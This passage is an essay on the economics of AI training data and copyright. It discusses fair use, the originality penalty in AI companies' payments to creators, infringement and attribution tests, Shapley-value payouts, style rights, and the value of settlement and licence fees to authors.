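Yang and Zhang (2025; also summarised by Liang and Lu) examine the supply of training material over time. When plenty of human work already exists, generous fair use can make society better off because developers can build better models without paying for that work. When new human work is scarce, the same policy backfires because it discourages the work that future models need. Language models can learn grammar from old novels but need new reporting to learn about recent events, such as this week's news from Sudan.

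In November 2022 DeviantArt, an online art site, introduced an image generator and made its members' art available for training by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found that digital artists then published 21 percent fewer works on the site, relative to artists who made physical crafts. The estimate doesn't separate the artists' objection to training from their fear of competition, because the site introduced the generator and the training default together. It also covers only works published on DeviantArt, so some artists may have kept working and posted elsewhere.

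### Why the right to refuse may still pay too little

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that AI companies will pay originators too little even if negotiating costs nothing. Supporters of strong copyright instead expect the two sides to agree on a fair price once the law establishes who owns what. In the paper's model, one AI company buys from many creators and sets the prices. More effort by a creator makes the company's model more accurate, but each extra unit of effort burdens the creator more than the last.

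Suppose each unit of a creator's effort adds $100 to the company's revenue. The creator's cost for an extra unit rises steadily, from nothing at the start to $100 at the tenth unit. Ten units are best for society, since any further effort would cost more than it added. To get ten units, however, the company would have to pay $100 for each one and would keep nothing. It earns the most by offering $50 per unit, which brings five units.

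| Arrangement | Units of effort | AI company's gain | Creator's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training is free | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Creator can refuse, company sets the price | 5 | $250 | $125 | $375 |
| Creators bargain together and split the gain equally with the company | 10 | $250 | $250 | $500 |

The shortfall is largest for original creators. If a creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, each unit of effort stays equally valuable to the company, and effort falls to half the best level, as in the example. For creators in a crowded field, it falls only to about 79 percent. When many people supply similar material, a small cut in supply makes the next unit much more valuable, so the company stops cutting sooner. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". The term means that original creators' effort falls further below what would be best for society,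 not that they earn a lower price per unit.

The penalty can grow worse if the company can't tell who is original and so pays everyone the same price. Suppose original material is worth $100 a unit, and the company already has so much ordinary material that more of it is worth nothing. If one creator in ten is original, the average unit is worth $10, so the company won't pay more than that. Original creators with better-paid work elsewhere then leave. In the model, accuracy eventually stops improving after they leave, however much ordinary material the company buys.

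This theory omits much of an author's income. It assumes creators earn only from the AI company, so they make nothing when training is free, but novelists also sell books to readers. Several AI companies compete for material, which should raise prices above what the theory's single buyer would pay. The estimate of half the best effort is therefore a warning that training fees might provide a weak incentive, not a prediction of how many novels people will write.

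### Bargaining as a group

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that sells many creators' work together, so the company can't get a lower price by dealing with each one separately. The intermediary would pay creators the full value of each extra unit of effort and adjust the total by a fixed sum. In the example, a creator gets $100 a unit for ten units, less a fixed $250. The creator still has a reason to supply the tenth unit, and the company keeps $250, as much as it earned by setting the price itself.

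The intermediary resembles ASCAP, but existing societies mostly save buyers and sellers the cost of negotiating, whereas this one would have to counter the company's market power and reward originality. It would probably also need an exemption from competition law, without which it could be ruled illegal, as the dress designers' boycott was.

The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, how much effort they make and what they could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and offer the scheme as a benchmark. Every illustrator has a reason to claim to be original. The intermediary could use the prices that people already pay for books and pictures as a guide, but these become less useful if AI companies become the main buyers.

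### Could the output exist without the work?

Dividing the money would be easier if one could trace each AI output to the works behind it. Liang and Lu propose a test that does this for infringement. Under their test, an output infringes a work if the system could not have produced it without that work in its training data.

If the existing novels rate 2, 5, 6 and 9 on a bleakness scale from 0 to 10, a system that can blend them can produce anything from 2 to 9. Without the novel at 9, it could reach only 6, so every output above 6 infringes that novel. Every output below 5 infringes the novel at 2 for the same reason. Only outputs from 5 to 6 depend on no single work. If other writers then publish novels at 3 and 8, everything from 3 to 8 can be generated without infringing any single novel.

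Liang and Lu prove that this can continue until almost nothing infringes when new works extend a field gradually, so that each has close neighbours and the system can reach any output by several routes. It need not happen when breakthroughs keep arriving. If someone publishes a novel at 30, every output between 9 and 30 depends on it. Liang and Lu expect literary fiction and avant-garde art to keep producing such works, and suggest that genre fiction may not. Their test could therefore leave romance and mystery writers, who are among the authors most exposed to dilution, with the weakest claims.

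The test also has a loophole. Suppose someone generates and publishes a novel at 8 that infringes the one at 9. A later system that trains on the imitation can reach 8 without the original, so similar outputs no longer infringe. Group claims are stronger because, if one author wrote the novels at both 8 and 9, removing either alone has little effect, but removing both leaves a large gap. Liang and Lu therefore extend the test to whole catalogues and to groups of authors who sue together.

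### Removing one artist from the training data

Retraining a large model without one artist's work would be very expensive. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided retraining by building image generators from many separate parts, each trained on only some of the images. To remove an artist's work, they switched off every part trained on it and generated the image again from the same starting conditions. They built 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images.

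Dai and Gifford found that removing any one image, person or artist from a system's training data made less difference the more images the system had trained on. One picture from a system trained on 1,336 artworks looked most like *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and it changed markedly when they removed Campin's work. A picture from a system trained on 50,000 artworks looked most like a landscape by Thomas Jones, but it hardly changed when they removed Jones's work. Paying the artist whose work an output most resembles could therefore reward someone whose work made little difference to it.

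Dai and Gifford checked their method by retraining 1,282 small models from scratch and found the same pattern. Some commercial systems train on about a billion images, so removing one artist's images should usually matter even less. But large models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. More importantly for style imitation, the experiments did not test requests for a named artist's style, where that artist's pictures are likely to matter more.

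An AI system might imitate a well-known artist even if it was not trained on the artist's own work. For example, its training data could lack David Hockney's paintings but contain parodies of *A Bigger Splash* or photographs in which it appears, and the system could learn from those. Zheng Dai called the Hockney example speculative when Yavuz asked about it for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026). Dai said, "The more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." If courts required proof that an output depended on one particular work, developers could reduce their legal risk by copying from more people.

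By contrast, a model fine-tuned on one novelist's complete works clearly depends on those books, because it would not exist without them. Liang and Lu's test is therefore most useful for the closest imitations of one author and least useful for the ordinary output of a model that has learned a little from each of many authors.

### Dividing the money

The difference one work makes is also a poor basis for payment. Suppose two illustrators draw in similar styles. A company would earn $80 from a model trained on either one's work and $100 from a model trained on both. Removing either illustrator's work would cost the company only $20, so paying each illustrator that amount would distribute only $40 of the $100. With thousands of similar illustrators, each would get almost nothing, even though the model would be worthless without any of their work.

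The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each person adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. If each of two illustrators adds $80 when joining first and $20 when joining second, each gets $50. But the calculation requires knowing what the model would earn with every combination of contributors, and 20 illustrators have more than a million combinations. Chaimanowong notes that the method is practical only for dividing money among a few large suppliers. Approximations require less computation, but researchers dispute how well they work for large models, and someone still has to decide what counts as a better output.

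Shutterstock, a stock-image company, divides licensing money among contributors according to how many images each supplied. This is easy to calculate, but it pays the same for a dull picture as for an excellent one. It also rewards people who upload thousands of AI-generated images, unless the company can detect and exclude those images.

A levy on AI companies would face the same problem. If AI companies earned $10 billion a year and paid 2 percent of it to originators, the fund would receive $200 million a year. That is about $415 for each of the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, or 20 cents for each image if it were divided among a billion images. ASCAP could base payments on how often radio stations played each song, but there is no such count of how often a language model uses a book.

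A workable compromise might be to pay originators according to how much people read, play or buy their works, and to use money from AI companies to increase those payments. This use is much easier to measure than a work's influence on a model. But the payments would reward popularity instead of usefulness for training, so a little-known writer whose technical manual greatly improved a model would get very little.

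### Should anyone own a style?

In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes (2025) describes how the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI-generated images imitating his style in 2023, and argues that such imitation threatens artists' creative brands. A right over style would let such an artist keep a larger share of the value their work creates and give others more reason to develop new styles.

A style right would also burden artists, who learn from one another's styles. Cormac McCarthy's early novels owe a great deal to William Faulkner, who died in 1962. A right lasting as long as copyright would have given Faulkner's heirs a claim on those novels. If a new novelist owed 5 percent of revenue to each of ten such influences, half the revenue would be gone before the novelist recovered any costs. Some rights holders might refuse permission. A compulsory licence would remove the risk of refusal, but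 the 1909 licence applied to identifiable songs, and nobody could list all the styles in a novel.

Geddes (2026) would instead strengthen artists' right to credit, for example by requiring AI companies to list copyrighted training works in information attached to each output. Buyers who liked a picture could then find the artist who developed the style, and later artists could still borrow. But buyers would learn nothing from a list of a billion works, and picking out the important ones runs into the same problem that Dai and Gifford found. Even a good label may bring the artist few customers, just as the links in Google's AI summaries have brought publishers few visitors.

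The case for a general right over style is weak because such a right would burden beginners most. The case for payment is stronger when a company sells a model fine-tuned on one artist's work, or charges users for pictures in the style of an artist they name. The company can record both uses, so nobody has to define a style or search the training data for its source. Human artists could still borrow freely. Users could avoid the fee by describing the style instead of naming the artist, so the rule would protect artists only against the most convenient form of imitation.

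### What the payments are worth

The Anthropic settlement pays about $3,000 a book, far more than the $81 it costs to generate an imitation of a novelist. For originators, the comparison that matters is with the income they stand to lose. The earlier estimate from Amazon data implies that AI books have reduced sales of human-written ones by 5 or 6 percent, and losses in the most exposed genres could be several times larger. The table applies both the estimated loss and a larger one to three invented books.

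| Value of the book without AI | Loss at 5.5 percent | Loss at 20 percent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,100 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| $200,000 | $11,000 | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $110,000 | $400,000 | $3,000 |

A flat payment can more than cover the loss on a modest book, but it is trivial for a bestseller. Publishers use the profits from a few successful books to cover their losses on many others, so underpaying for the successful ones discourages investment the most. Anthropic also pays the $3,000 only once, and the author and publisher may have to share it.

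Licence fees can recur. If a developer renewed the HarperCollins licence every three years forever, its $5,000 payments would be worth about $19,300 today at the 10 percent discount rate used earlier. For a book with a first-copy cost of $100,000 and a five-week lead over imitators, that would reduce the share of profit the originator has to retain from 49 to 40 percent. A single payment of $3,000 would reduce it only to 48 percent. Payments from five developers on the same recurring terms would cover almost all of the book's first-copy cost.

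That calculation is optimistic. HarperCollins offered the licence only for selected older titles, whose costs their publishers had already paid, and a developer may not want to renew once it can learn the same things elsewhere. An author deciding whether to start a new book can't count on such an offer. The Anthropic settlement also pays only for existing books, so a beginner who hasn't published one gets nothing.
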